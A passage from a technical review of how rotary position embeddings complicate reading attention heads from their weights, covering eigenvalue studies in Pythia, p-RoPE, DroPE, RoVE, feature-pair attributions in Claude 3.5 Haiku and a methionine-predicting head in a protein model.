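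Deleting the imaginary part removes the direction and can also shrink a plane's contribution to the score. If the plane's query and key are at an angle φ, its contribution ranges between ±|q||k| before the edit and ±|q||k| cos φ after it. The range shrinks by 46% in the fast-plane example, and to zero when the query and key are at a right angle. Some of the damage could therefore come from weaker scores rather than the loss of direction. The head's position curve in Pythia-410m supports Li's interpretation, since its peak at the previous token flattens after the edit. Scaling the remaining cosine part up to the plane's original amplitude would help separate the two effects.

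The edit may also leave some directional dependence in place because it changes only the product of W_Q and W_K. The contribution of Pythia's query and key biases still depends on the sign of the offset, and Li lists the unchanged biases as a limitation of the study.

### When the pattern appears during training

The Pythia models have public checkpoints from many stages of training. Li used 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m, from random weights to step 143,000, to trace the head that became each model's main previous-token head.

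For roughly the first half billion tokens of text, this head was indistinguishable from the others. Its previous-token score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rose abruptly, reaching 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models. Induction appeared in the same period. The head's imaginary share was lower than that of about 96% of heads at step 512, but in the top tenth by step 1,000. Li concludes that behaviour and weights changed together, as far as the spacing of the checkpoints can show. If anything, the figures for step 512 suggest that the behaviour began to change first.

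In the weights, the head's imaginary share rose only from 0.500 to 0.578 over the whole of training. The previous-token heads kept roughly the D_head they had with random weights, while the median over all heads fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other, mostly after induction had formed. The high percentiles in the comparison of seven models therefore arise at least partly because other heads lose their complex eigenvalues. In both Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, the head in which deleting the imaginary part did the most harm has a D_head of 0.61, the same as the median in an untrained Pythia.

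Before collecting the data, Li asked whether the eigenvalues would predict which head would attend to the previous token. They did not. The paper's title refers to this finding, that the pattern is a fingerprint left by training rather than a blueprint for it.

### Training models without one part

A trained head can depend on its imaginary part even if training could have found a solution that doesn't. To test whether training could find one, Li trained small transformers from scratch with an extra penalty on one part of the weights. The models had two attention layers, each with four 32-dimensional heads, and no feed-forward layers.

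Each training sequence had its own random rule that assigned a successor to each token. The next token followed this rule 90% of the time and was random otherwise. Because the rule changed with each sequence, a model couldn't memorise it and had to learn a circuit made up of a previous-token head and an induction head. Li trained five models for each condition and recorded how many steps they took to form the circuit.

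| Position scheme | Penalty | Steps to form the circuit | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added vectors | None | 600 | |
| Added vectors | On the antisymmetric part of the static matrix | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| RoPE | None | 940 | |
| RoPE | On the antisymmetric part of the static matrix | About 1,560 | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | On the imaginary parts Im M_t | About 1,300 | 1.4 times |

All the models eventually learned the task equally well. The delays were statistically significant, and in three of the four planned comparisons every model in the slower group took longer than every model in the faster one.

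The RoPE models with a symmetric static matrix are the most important case for anyone reading a head from its weights, because their scores depend on direction but the static matrix contains no sign of it. The static matrix was almost perfectly symmetric, with an antisymmetric share of at most 0.005. The imaginary share of their previous-token heads was still 0.52, and their position curves were indistinguishable from those of the unconstrained models. The penalty had no direct effect on the imaginary parts because the static matrix doesn't contain them. Wendler's construction shows that a directional head can have a symmetric static matrix, and this experiment shows that training can produce one.

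With added position vectors, a symmetric matrix gives any two tokens the same score in both directions, but attention can still be directional after causal masking. The penalised models with added vectors also formed previous-token heads. These heads gave high scores to the neighbours on both sides, and the causal mask removed the later one. Li's claim that directional attention through a symmetric matrix is impossible with added position vectors therefore holds only for the scores before masking.

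The RoPE models without imaginary parts must do something similar. Their previous-token heads had an imaginary share of 0.005, so essentially only cosines remained, yet their position curves still peaked at the previous token. An example with two planes and invented weights shows how this can work. Take the score 3.3 cos(0.5τ) − cos τ:

| Offset τ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.22 |

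The next token and the previous token tie for the highest score, and the mask leaves only the previous one. The negative cosine pushes the current token's score below its neighbours' scores. The margin is only 0.06, compared with 0.46 in the fast-plane example, even though the two cosines together have more than four times the weight used in that example. A head of this kind therefore needs either larger weights or a careful combination of many planes. That may be why this kind of head took longer to appear in training, but Li didn't test what caused the delay.

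The deletion and penalty experiments give different results because they intervene at different stages. Deleting the imaginary part of a finished head breaks a circuit whose other parts have adapted to it, whereas penalising it from the start lets those parts adapt to something else. A large loss after deletion is therefore evidence that the model uses the imaginary part, but is not evidence that the model had to use it.

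The paper reports that several of Li's predictions for these experiments failed. Li had expected that suppressing the imaginary parts would do more than delay the circuit, and that requiring a symmetric static matrix wouldn't slow RoPE models down. The greatest surprise was how much symmetry slowed the models with added vectors, since large trained models of this kind have previous-token heads with few complex eigenvalues. Li suggests that large models reach this solution because they train on about a thousand times as much data. The predictions are in a project plan in Li's code repository, and the version history shows when they were written.

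It is uncertain how far the results apply to large language models. A two-layer model trained on one task has little need to use its rotary planes for anything else, whereas a head in Llama may need the same planes for content. The experiments also penalised the antisymmetric part and the imaginary parts in separate RoPE models, so they don't show whether a model could work with neither. Li says that larger pretraining runs with the same penalties would be the most direct way to refute the paper's conclusions, and that the comparison between models needs a second fully rotary family, such as Qwen or Mistral.

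## Heads that leave some coordinates unrotated

The Pythia models that Li studied rotate only a quarter of each head's coordinates. The other three quarters work as they would in a head with no position encoding, so a single query-key matrix describes them exactly at every distance.

Let W_Q^u and W_K^u be the rows of W_Q and W_K that produce the unrotated coordinates, and W_Q^r and W_K^r the rows that produce the rotated ones. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the score has two parts:

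s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Q^u)ᵀ W_K^u x_j + x_iᵀ (W_Q^r)ᵀ R_τ W_K^r x_j

Only the second part of the score depends on the offset τ. The first part uses a fixed matrix, F = (W_Q^u)ᵀ W_K^u, whose rank is at most the number of unrotated coordinates. One can compute F from the weights and inspect its singular vectors, eigenvalues or vocabulary table as in a plain head. The findings apply to this part of the score at any distance.

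The static matrix W_QK(0) is the sum of F and (W_Q^r)ᵀ W_K^r, and the second term gives the right score only at distance 0. Code that multiplies W_Qᵀ by W_K computes this sum, so to get F one has to leave out the rotated rows first. If the model has a query bias, as Pythia does, the unrotated part of that bias also adds a preference for certain key tokens that is the same for every query and at every distance.

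The split holds for any partly rotated head, but F may explain little of the head's attention because the rotated part can be larger.

### A bracket-matching head in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the two parts in a head of Pythia-1B. They gave the model strings of nested brackets, using four types of bracket. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket about 60% of the time.

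L14H1 is one of several heads that pass on the type of the open bracket. When Ji and colleagues removed from its output the three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets, the model's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. The head has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates.

Their first test recalculated the head's attention using each part of the score alone and checked whether the highest weight fell on the matching opening bracket. They averaged the results over matching distances from 2 to 24, counting each distance range equally.

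| Part of the score | Highest attention on the matching bracket |
|---|---|
| Both parts | 17.57% |
| Unrotated part only | 15.27% |
| Rotated part only | 0.041% |

This test shows that the unrotated coordinates are enough on their own to find the bracket almost as often as the whole head does. The rotated coordinates alone do far worse than chance, which is at least 1.25% when picking from at most 80 tokens. They must therefore consistently favour other tokens. A preference for the current or previous token would have this effect, because the test doesn't include matching brackets at those distances.

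The rotated part still seems to help, since the whole head succeeds more often than the unrotated part alone. An example with invented scores shows how it can help without ever finding the bracket itself:

| Contribution to the score | Current token (τ = 0) | Matching bracket (τ = 4) | Another open bracket (τ = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated part | 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Rotated part | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
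| Total | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The unrotated part gives the wrong bracket the highest score by a narrow margin, and the rotated part gives the current token the highest score. Their sum is highest for the correct bracket, because that bracket is nearer and the rotated part adds slightly more for nearby tokens, which outweighs the small difference in content scores between the two brackets.

In the second test, Ji and colleagues held position fixed and changed content. They replaced the key at the matching bracket with the key of a different type of opening bracket at the same position in another string. RoPE rotates both keys by the same angle, so any change in attention must come from their content. Average attention to that position fell from 0.1833 to 0.0632 over 6,212 pairs.

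The swap changes all 256 coordinates, so this test, unlike the first, doesn't separate the rotated coordinates from the unrotated ones. A fully rotary head that matches content through slow planes could give the same result. The test also doesn't show that the head responds to bracket type specifically, because the new key carries other information about the string it came from, such as how many brackets were open there. Swapping in a bracket of the same type from another string would separate the effect of bracket type from the effect of this other information.

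The low rates in the first test limit what F can explain. Even with both parts, the head attends most to some other token in more than 80% of cases. This is partly because the task is hard for a model that gets 40% of the closing brackets wrong, and because other heads also contribute to the task. Giving long distances the same weight as short ones may also lower the average. The rates of 15.27% and 17.57% measure only how often the head finds the bracket, so their ratio doesn't mean that F accounts for 87% of the head's attention.

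Both tests used scores on actual strings, so neither shows which features F matches. Ji and colleagues also identified directions in the residual stream that represent the list of open brackets. Multiplying F by these directions on both sides would show whether F matches a bracket with its place in that list.

### Choosing which planes to leave unrotated

A developer can make F larger or smaller by choosing which coordinates to rotate. Pythia's 64 rotated coordinates form 32 planes with frequencies from 1 down to about 0.0001 radians per token. Some of these planes rotate slowly enough to match content over long distances, so part of the head's content matching may lie outside F.

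*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* proposes p-RoPE, which instead keeps the fastest fraction p of the planes and sets the frequencies of the rest to zero. With p = 0.25, a head with 256 dimensions has the same split as L14H1, with 64 rotated coordinates and 192 unrotated ones. But the slowest rotated plane has a frequency of about 0.11, so it completes a turn every 58 tokens. All the slower planes belong to F, so F should capture more of what the head matches at long range.

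Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with different versions of RoPE and a context of 8,192 tokens. The table gives their perplexity on held-out text from Wikipedia and from FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers.

| Planes left unrotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter (p = 0.75) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
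| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters (p = 0.25) | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Barbero and colleagues conclude that leaving the slowest quarter of the planes unrotated improves the model. The improvement is 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2, and it could be chance because they report only one figure for each version. Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated gave nearly the same result as full RoPE on Wikipedia, which weakens the case for choosing the slow planes. The more useful finding for interpretability is that a model can have an exact fixed part without measurably raising perplexity. Enlarging that part to three quarters of the planes raised perplexity by 1 to 1.5%.

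A p-RoPE head would also stabilize some preferences that drift under RoPE. With p = 0.75, plane 119 in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head would be part of F, so its preference for the BOS marker would no longer reverse on long texts.

The slowest plane that still rotates would turn by about 8.8 radians over 8,192 tokens, more than a full turn. None of the rotated planes would then meet Jonasson's frequency condition for a rotary offset feature, so a head would need another way to suppress attention to distant tokens. This follows from the formula, but the published comparison covers only perplexity and doesn't show how the heads of these models adapted.

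### Planes that hardly turn

Fully rotary models have no exact F, but their slowest planes may turn so little that removing their rotation makes no difference. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, tested this by switching off the rotation of the slowest planes in trained models, without retraining, and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The figures in brackets, calculated from each model's RoPE base, show how far the fastest affected plane would normally turn over that length.

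| Model | All planes rotated | Slowest tenth unrotated | Slowest quarter unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.52 | 2.70 (1.0 radian) | 81.66 (4.1 radians) |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.54 | 2.58 (1.1) | Over 100 (4.1) |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.29 | 2.29 (0.03) | 2.29 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.22 | 6.22 (0.02) | 6.22 (0.1) |
| Phi-3 Small | 2.84 | 46.11 (0.02) | 46.36 (0.1) |

Oka and colleagues relate these results to what they call the frequency band, the plane in which a head's queries and keys are longest for nearly all tokens. In Llama-3 8B, the band lies on average about two thirds of the way from the fastest plane to the slowest. The slowest quarter of the planes is below it and can lose its rotation harmlessly. In Gemma, the band is about nine tenths of the way down, so switching off rotation in the slowest quarter affects the band.

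They suggest that the planes below the band might not contribute to performance. But the experiment, like the similar test by Cheng and colleagues, removes only the planes' rotation, so it shows only that the model doesn't need them to rotate at this length. That is unsurprising for Llama-3 and Qwen3, since these planes hardly rotate anyway.

Phi-3 Small is an exception. Oka and colleagues suggest that its sparse attention, in which some layers skip blocks of tokens, makes it use the slow planes more effectively. But removing a rotation of at most 0.02 radians should barely change any score, and removing it from a tenth of the planes does almost the same damage as removing it from a quarter. An error in how the test handled this model seems more likely.

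For the other models, the result gives a tested cut-off for the slow-plane matrix. Summing A_t over the planes below the band gives an approximate F, which should be accurate for texts of about this length. The approximation gets worse on longer texts because the slow planes turn further. At 100,000 tokens, the fastest plane in Llama-3's slowest quarter turns by 5.3 radians. Perplexity also measures the whole model, so it could miss an individual head that relies on the slow rotation.

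The band's location depends on the RoPE base and the training length. Oka and colleagues argue that training should favour the plane whose cosine varies most over the training length, one that turns by about 3.66 radians. The bands they measured are somewhat slower, turning by roughly 0.7 to 3 radians. All of these are less than a full turn, so the bands could be rotary offset features of the kind Jonasson describes rather than a sign of content matching.

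Raising the base moves more planes below the band. In small models trained on 512-token sequences with a base of 500,000, switching off the rotation of half the planes left perplexity at 19.35. With a base of 512, switching off a tenth of the planes raised it from 19.58 to 20.18. A high base therefore enlarges the part of a head that one fixed matrix can describe, at least over the training length.

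### Removing position embeddings after training

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, remove RoPE from every layer of a trained model, then briefly train the model on texts of the original length so that it can adapt. They use this method, DroPE, to help models handle longer texts, but it also gives every head a single, exact query-key matrix.

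In their main comparison, they trained a half-billion-parameter model on 14 billion tokens, then removed RoPE and trained it on another 2 billion. Its perplexity matched that of a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens and was lower than that of a model that never had position embeddings. They also applied the method to Llama2-7B, with 20 billion tokens of further training.

One reason to start with RoPE is that models learn to attend by position more slowly without it. Gelberg and colleagues found that, at initialisation, gradients towards diagonal and previous-token attention are much weaker in models without position embeddings, especially in deeper layers. They also proved that if every token in a text is identical, each head in such a model spreads its attention evenly and the output is the same at every position. A rotary previous-token head would still attend to the previous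 token in that text.

After the removal, a head can single out the previous token only if earlier layers have written the necessary positional information into the residual stream. The causal mask still allows them to do this, for instance through the constant vector at the BOS marker. The query-key matrix no longer changes with distance, but the residual vectors must carry more information about position. Unlike GPT-2, the model has no learned position vectors to multiply by the matrix, so researchers have to run the model to find the positional directions.

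The further training also changes W_Q and W_K, so a head's new matrix describes a different model and does not explain what that head did with RoPE. Comparing the new matrix with the old W_QK(τ) at several offsets would show which heads kept their content matching and which took on another role.

### Rotating the values as well

All the schemes described so far leave the value path alone, so W_OV is the same at every distance. *RoVE* changes this by rotating each value according to its token's position and then undoing the query position's rotation after the head has added up the values. The matrix that determines what a head copies becomes

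W_OV(τ) = W_O R_τ W_V

A RoVE head therefore has two families of matrices, one for where it attends and one for what it copies. The difficulties with eigenvalues and singular vectors apply to both. For example, if W_O and W_V are both the identity in a plane with θ = 1, the eigenvalue test at τ = 0 correctly identifies copying, but at τ = 3 the head writes almost the opposite of the original vector. An induction head that copies tokens from many distances would have to rely on slow planes for its values too.

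Tracing an induction circuit through the weights would also take more care. The previous-token head always copies from one token back, so its value path uses W_OV(1) rather than W_OV(0). The induction head's match then depends on the product of W_QK(τ) and W_OV^prev(1), and its output depends on its own W_OV(τ).

In models with 354 million parameters, RoVE lowered perplexity from 15.64 to 15.52 at the training length of 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity fell from 48.61 to 18.40 when both models used YaRN, a method that adjusts RoPE's frequencies for longer texts. *RoVE* notes that DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from 2026, uses the same operation for another reason. Its keys and values are the same vectors, so the values carry the keys' rotation, and the model has to rotate the head's output back. An analysis of what DeepSeek-V4's heads copy therefore also has to account for distance.

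## Explaining individual attention scores feature by feature

Explaining why a head attended to one token in a particular text involves a single offset τ, and therefore a single matrix, W_QK(τ). The task is to divide the score this matrix gives among the features of the two tokens. Most published methods for this use formulas for heads without rotation, so applying them to a rotary head takes some care.

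### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σ_f a_f v_f + b + e

Here v_f is the direction of feature f, and a_f is its activation, which is zero for most features at any one token. The bias b is the same for every token, and the error e is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

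Substituting this sum for both x_i and x_j splits the score into one term for each combination of a query-side part and a key-side part. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the expansion without the error. Leaving aside the constant √d_head, it is

s_ij ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g v_fᵀ W_QK v_g + Σ_f a_f v_fᵀ W_QK b + Σ_g a_g bᵀ W_QK v_g + bᵀ W_QK b

where f runs over the query token's features and g over the key token's. With 50 active features at each token, there are 2,500 feature pairs, and the bias and error bring the total to 52², or 2,704 terms. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions, sort them by size and read the largest.

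The terms add up to the score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. The same calculation shows which feature pairs lower those tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues still have to search for the important negative terms by hand.

To decide which heads to examine, they calculate how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another. If feature s is active at token j and feature t at token i one layer later, a head's contribution is

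a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) A_ij

RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so this formula would also hold in a rotary model. An autoencoder at every layer keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of paths through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

### Why Claude attends to "Sally"

In one of Kamath and colleagues' prompts, the narrator recalls visits to an Aunt Sally, and the next sentence breaks off just after a second "Aunt". Haiku continues it with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier analysis treated attention patterns as fixed, so it showed that features on the first "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to that position.

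The QK attributions suggest a two-step explanation. At the first "Sally", a small group of heads attends to "Aunt" and passes on the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a "title preceding name" feature on the key side, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". They appear to search both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles.

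To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" key, but only in the calculation of attention scores and only in the 3 to 10% of heads that contributed most. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The values were unchanged, so the experiment is good evidence that these features guide attention rather than merely supply the name. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

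The explanation of the first step leaves out distance. In this prompt, "Aunt" is the only title before "Sally", so matching a first name with a title is enough to find "Aunt". In "Uncle Bob met Aunt Sally", the same rule would match "Sally" with both "Uncle" and "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when a text contains several titles, since the name should go with the most recent one, but they leave this for future work.

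They don't say which position scheme Haiku uses. If the model adds position vectors to the residual stream, position can appear among the autoencoder's features, in its bias or in its error. If it uses RoPE, the score also depends on positional information outside the residual stream, as they note in a footnote. They expect the method to extend to all the common types of attention they know of, but their formula uses a single W_QK.

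In a rotary head, leaving out the bias can also hide a positional preference, because the last term of the expansion, bᵀ W_QK(τ) b, varies with distance. In Wendler's hand-built previous-token head, an autoencoder could put the constant component entirely into b, and this term would then be the whole score. A list of feature pairs would be empty even though the head attends almost entirely to one token.

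### Heads that check whether two things agree

When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, Haiku answers "No". Kamath and colleagues traced the two answers back to two groups of heads, which they call concordance heads and discordance heads. Both can attend from the color to "banana". The pair of features for "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the pair for "red" and "banana" does the opposite. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the stated one, as they had expected.

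Changing the query-side features from yellow to red was enough to switch the answer from "Yes" to "No". As expected, it also lowered attention in the concordance heads and raised it in the discordance heads. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" took larger changes. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single discordance head can signal that something is wrong.

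After finding the heads, they noticed that the eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This supports the interpretation without relying on the autoencoder's features, but in a rotary model the eigenvalues would depend on the offset between the query and key tokens. In "banana is yellow", the color is two tokens after "banana" if each word is one token, so the relevant eigenvalues would be those of W_QK(2).

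The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". If each number is one token, 23 is again two tokens after the 5 or 6, so the two examples cover different kinds of content but perhaps only one distance. Inserting words between "banana" and "yellow" would show whether the heads still work over longer distances.

### One feature pair at two distances

In a rotary head, the term for query feature f and key feature g is

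a_f a_g v_fᵀ W_QK(τ) v_g = a_f a_g Σ_t ρ_t cos(τθ_t − φ_t)

where ρ_t is the product of the lengths of W_Q v_f and W_K v_g in plane t, and φ_t is the angle between them. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) divides the score between a whole query and a whole key in the same way, with one term per frequency and a phase that depends on distance. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of sum for pairs of weight pieces, while *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* moves the rotation into the token vectors.

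The sign of the sum can change with distance. Suppose a head has one plane with θ = 1, and its only feature pair is "first name" on the query side and "title" on the key side. Let the activations be 2 and 3, let both features have length one in the plane, and let the key point one radian anticlockwise from the query. The term is then 6 cos(τ − 1). In "Uncle Bob met Aunt Sally", the scores for the query "Sally" are:

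| Key token | Offset τ | Feature-pair term | Attention weight | Term from the static matrix | Attention weight from the static matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 1 | 6.00 | 0.99 | 3.24 | 0.47 |
| Uncle | 4 | −5.94 | Below 0.01 | 3.24 | 0.47 |

The other three tokens have a score of 0 in this invented example. The same feature pair increases attention to "Aunt" and reduces it to "Uncle", although both words activate the title feature equally. The static matrix divides attention equally between them. A title seven tokens back would get a score of 5.76, so a real head would need more planes to select the most recent title.

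The change of sign also affects experiments like the one on "Sally". Doubling the title feature on both keys would raise the score of "Aunt" by 6 and lower the score of "Uncle" by 5.94. An intervention at one distance therefore doesn't show what the same features do at another distance.

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a similar preference in a model without RoPE. In it, "then" attends to an earlier "If" because one pair of features has a positive score. A second pair, which represents position, has a negative score when "If" occurs much earlier. Because the two scores are separate terms, a researcher can see that the content still matches and that distance lowers the total score. In a rotary head, a single term can combine both effects.

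Their experiments use GPT-2 small, whose residual stream contains position vectors, so one of their published lists of feature pairs includes features labelled "pos69" and "pos81" alongside features for words. They turn such lists into rules, for example that an output feature becomes active when "then" follows "If" at any distance. With up to about 100 rules per output feature, they could describe most of the features they studied reasonably well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. To apply a rule, they only check whether the pair's score is positive. In a rotary head, this check would have to account for distance.

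Calculating the scores for all pairs of features in advance would also be harder. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes doing this so that attention patterns are quick to calculate on new text. It finds that few pairs interact strongly, but notes that an analysis of attention must also account for positional variation. In a head with 64 rotary planes, storing 128 numbers per pair, one for each of the head's fixed matrices, would be enough to calculate the score at any distance.

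### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

A sparse autoencoder might not have a feature for the property that a head uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this problem by starting with a property they choose themselves. Suppose a prompt lists fruits, animals and vehicles and then asks for the fruits. They take the query q of the last token, the key k⁺ of a fruit and the key k⁻ of another item, and average over many prompts:

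ΔC = average(q k⁺ᵀ) − average(q k⁻ᵀ)

ΔC is a d_head × d_head matrix. The subtraction cancels whatever affects both kinds of key equally. The singular vectors of ΔC give the query and key directions that the head uses to match the property. Lee and colleagues define the property's dimension as the number of singular values that account for 99% of the sum of their squares.

They first tested the method on small single-head models trained to find the item that matched a query on two hidden properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions to represent the properties separately, but not when the properties had to share dimensions. Swapping both properties between two keys moved all of the attention from one item to the other. The toy models have no position encoding, so this test doesn't show how well the method works when queries and keys are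 rotated.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that attend to the listed items belonging to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories took up one dimension. Swapping the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional space moved much more attention than swapping them in a random space of the same size. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads also use information that the method didn't find.

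The single dimension per category is less informative than it looks. If all the queries are for fruits and the remaining variation between them is unrelated to the keys, ΔC is the outer product of the average query and the difference between the average keys. This product always has rank one, however complex the head's representation of fruit is.

Their other examples concern nine pairs of objects and boxes, such as jam in box Z, followed by a question about where one object is. A model can find the answer by using the jam's position as second in the list or by matching the word "jam". The order took up two or three dimensions in most heads, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Changing either component of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

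Both language models use RoPE, but Lee and colleagues don't say whether they record queries and keys before or after the rotation. Their formulas contain no rotation, and they mention rotary encodings only in their review of earlier work. The choice affects how to interpret the sum of ΔC's diagonal entries, which is the average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys. These are the model's own scores if the vectors were recorded after the rotation, but scores computed with the static matrix if they were recorded before it.

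Recording after the rotation also has a drawback, because averaging keys from different positions can cancel their components in the fast planes, where the keys point in different directions. In a plane with θ = 1, if a key of length one is rotated to six consecutive positions, the average of the six vectors has a length of only 0.05. A head could therefore depend on such a plane even though the plane contributes little to ΔC.

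The result for the boxes also depends on the choice. A box's place in the list largely determines its position in the text, so RoPE alone would separate otherwise identical keys by order. One rotary plane has two dimensions, which is close to the two or three that Lee and colleagues found. The queries all come from the end of the prompt, so RoPE can't explain why they also group by order. Their content must carry some information about order, but part of the pattern in the keys could still come from rotation.

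Exchanging components after the rotation would also move a key's original angle to its new position, so the head would score that component as if it were still at its old distance from the query. Lee and colleagues have published their code, so it should be possible to check whether they exchanged components before or after the rotation. In either case, putting filler sentences of different lengths between the boxes would separate the effect of order from that of position.

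### Learning query and key features together

An older method learns features specifically for attention. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained two networks on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one to produce queries and one to produce keys. Softmax removes most variation in low scores, so they trained the networks mainly to reproduce attention patterns rather than the original queries and keys. They then trained a mask that removed as many feature pairs as possible without changing the patterns much.

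In the three layers studied, the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of about 69 million entries, each representing a feature pair in one head. Much of this reduction came from the 80 to 95% of features that were never active after training. Among the features still in use, the mask removed 80 to 90% of the pairs. Some of the remaining pairs were plausible, such as a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that could be dates, but many were hard to interpret.

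The post doesn't treat position separately. Because GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, the learned features can mix position with content. A commenter raised this concern and suggested measuring how much of each feature's activation position explains. A share near 0% or 100% for every feature would mean the method had separated position from content well. The commenter also recommended handling position separately and thought this would be easy in rotary models, since RoPE adds no positional information to the residual stream.

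Even in a rotary model, earlier layers can write position into the residual stream, as Ruscio and colleagues found. Adapting the method to a rotary model would require little change to the first stage of training, because one can rotate the learned queries and keys before computing attention. The second stage assigns one fixed number to each feature pair in each head, and this number would have to become a function of the distance between the two tokens.

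### A positional gate in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, include the rotation in their analysis from the start. They studied ESM2-8M, a small RoPE model that predicts hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. Each head has 16 dimensions and therefore eight rotary planes. Cells begin building nearly all proteins with the amino acid methionine, although they often remove it later. With the first amino acid hidden, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences, including all the random ones. It also predicted methionine for most of 500 proteins whose recorded sequence starts with a different amino acid.

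One head in the last layer, L6H8, is mainly responsible. It attends from the hidden amino acid to the BOS marker just before the sequence and copies information that favours methionine. The head's input from BOS is nearly the same wherever the hidden amino acid is, so the query must determine when the head attends to BOS.

To separate the effects of the query's content and its rotation, they hid an amino acid inside the sequence and replaced parts of its query with those from the first position. Replacing only the content led the model to predict methionine in 34% of cases, replacing only the rotation gave 1%, and replacing both gave 93%. Part of the content comes from earlier heads that use RoPE to recognise the first position. Giving L6H8 and twelve of these earlier heads the first position's rotation raised the share of methionine predictions from zero to 79%, even though the model was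 still processing an internal amino acid.

Jedryszek and Crook then divided the score between the query and BOS by frequency. They wrote each plane's contribution as |q||k| cos α, where α is the angle between the rotated query and key. They asked how much of the change between the first position and position 10 came from the query's length and how much from its direction. RoPE can't change a vector's length, so any change in length must come from earlier layers. Over all eight planes, they attributed 39% of the change to length and 61% to direction.

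These percentages depend heavily on how one divides a change in a product between its factors. In the fastest plane, the query's length falls from 1.14 to 0.15 and the cosine falls from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Together these reduce the contribution from about 6.1 to nearly zero. Size accounts for about 87% of the fall if one shrinks the query first, but direction accounts for almost all of it if one turns the query first. Jedryszek and Crook average the two calculations and report an even split for this plane.

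The share for direction also doesn't measure the effect of RoPE alone, because earlier layers can change the query's direction before RoPE rotates it. Ten more tokens of distance rotate the fastest plane by 10 radians. That alone would change a cosine of 0.8 to either −0.35 or −1.00, depending on which side of the key the query starts. The measured cosine is close to zero, so the query's content has probably changed direction as well. This is only a rough check, because the published values are averages over 57 sequences.

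In another experiment, Jedryszek and Crook shifted the position used to rotate L6H8's query by up to 50 tokens without changing the query's content. The margin between methionine and its strongest competitor rose and fell about every six tokens, the period of the fastest plane. When they shifted the query and key equally, the result stayed the same, as expected if only the offset between them matters.

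Finally, they removed RoPE from the full model and from an isolated circuit containing only the components needed to predict methionine at the first position. The table shows how often each version predicted methionine.

| Version | First position | Internal positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with RoPE | 100% | 0% |
| Full model without RoPE | 100% | 0% |
| Isolated circuit with RoPE | 100% | 41% |
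| Isolated circuit without RoPE | 100% | 100% |

In the isolated circuit, RoPE acts as a gate that prevents the model from predicting methionine at most internal positions. Without RoPE, the circuit scores every hidden amino acid as if it were at the same position as BOS, which is one token before the start of the protein. The static query-key matrix also treats the two positions as the same. It would show why L6H8 attends to BOS at the first position, but would miss the part of the gate that comes from the rotation.

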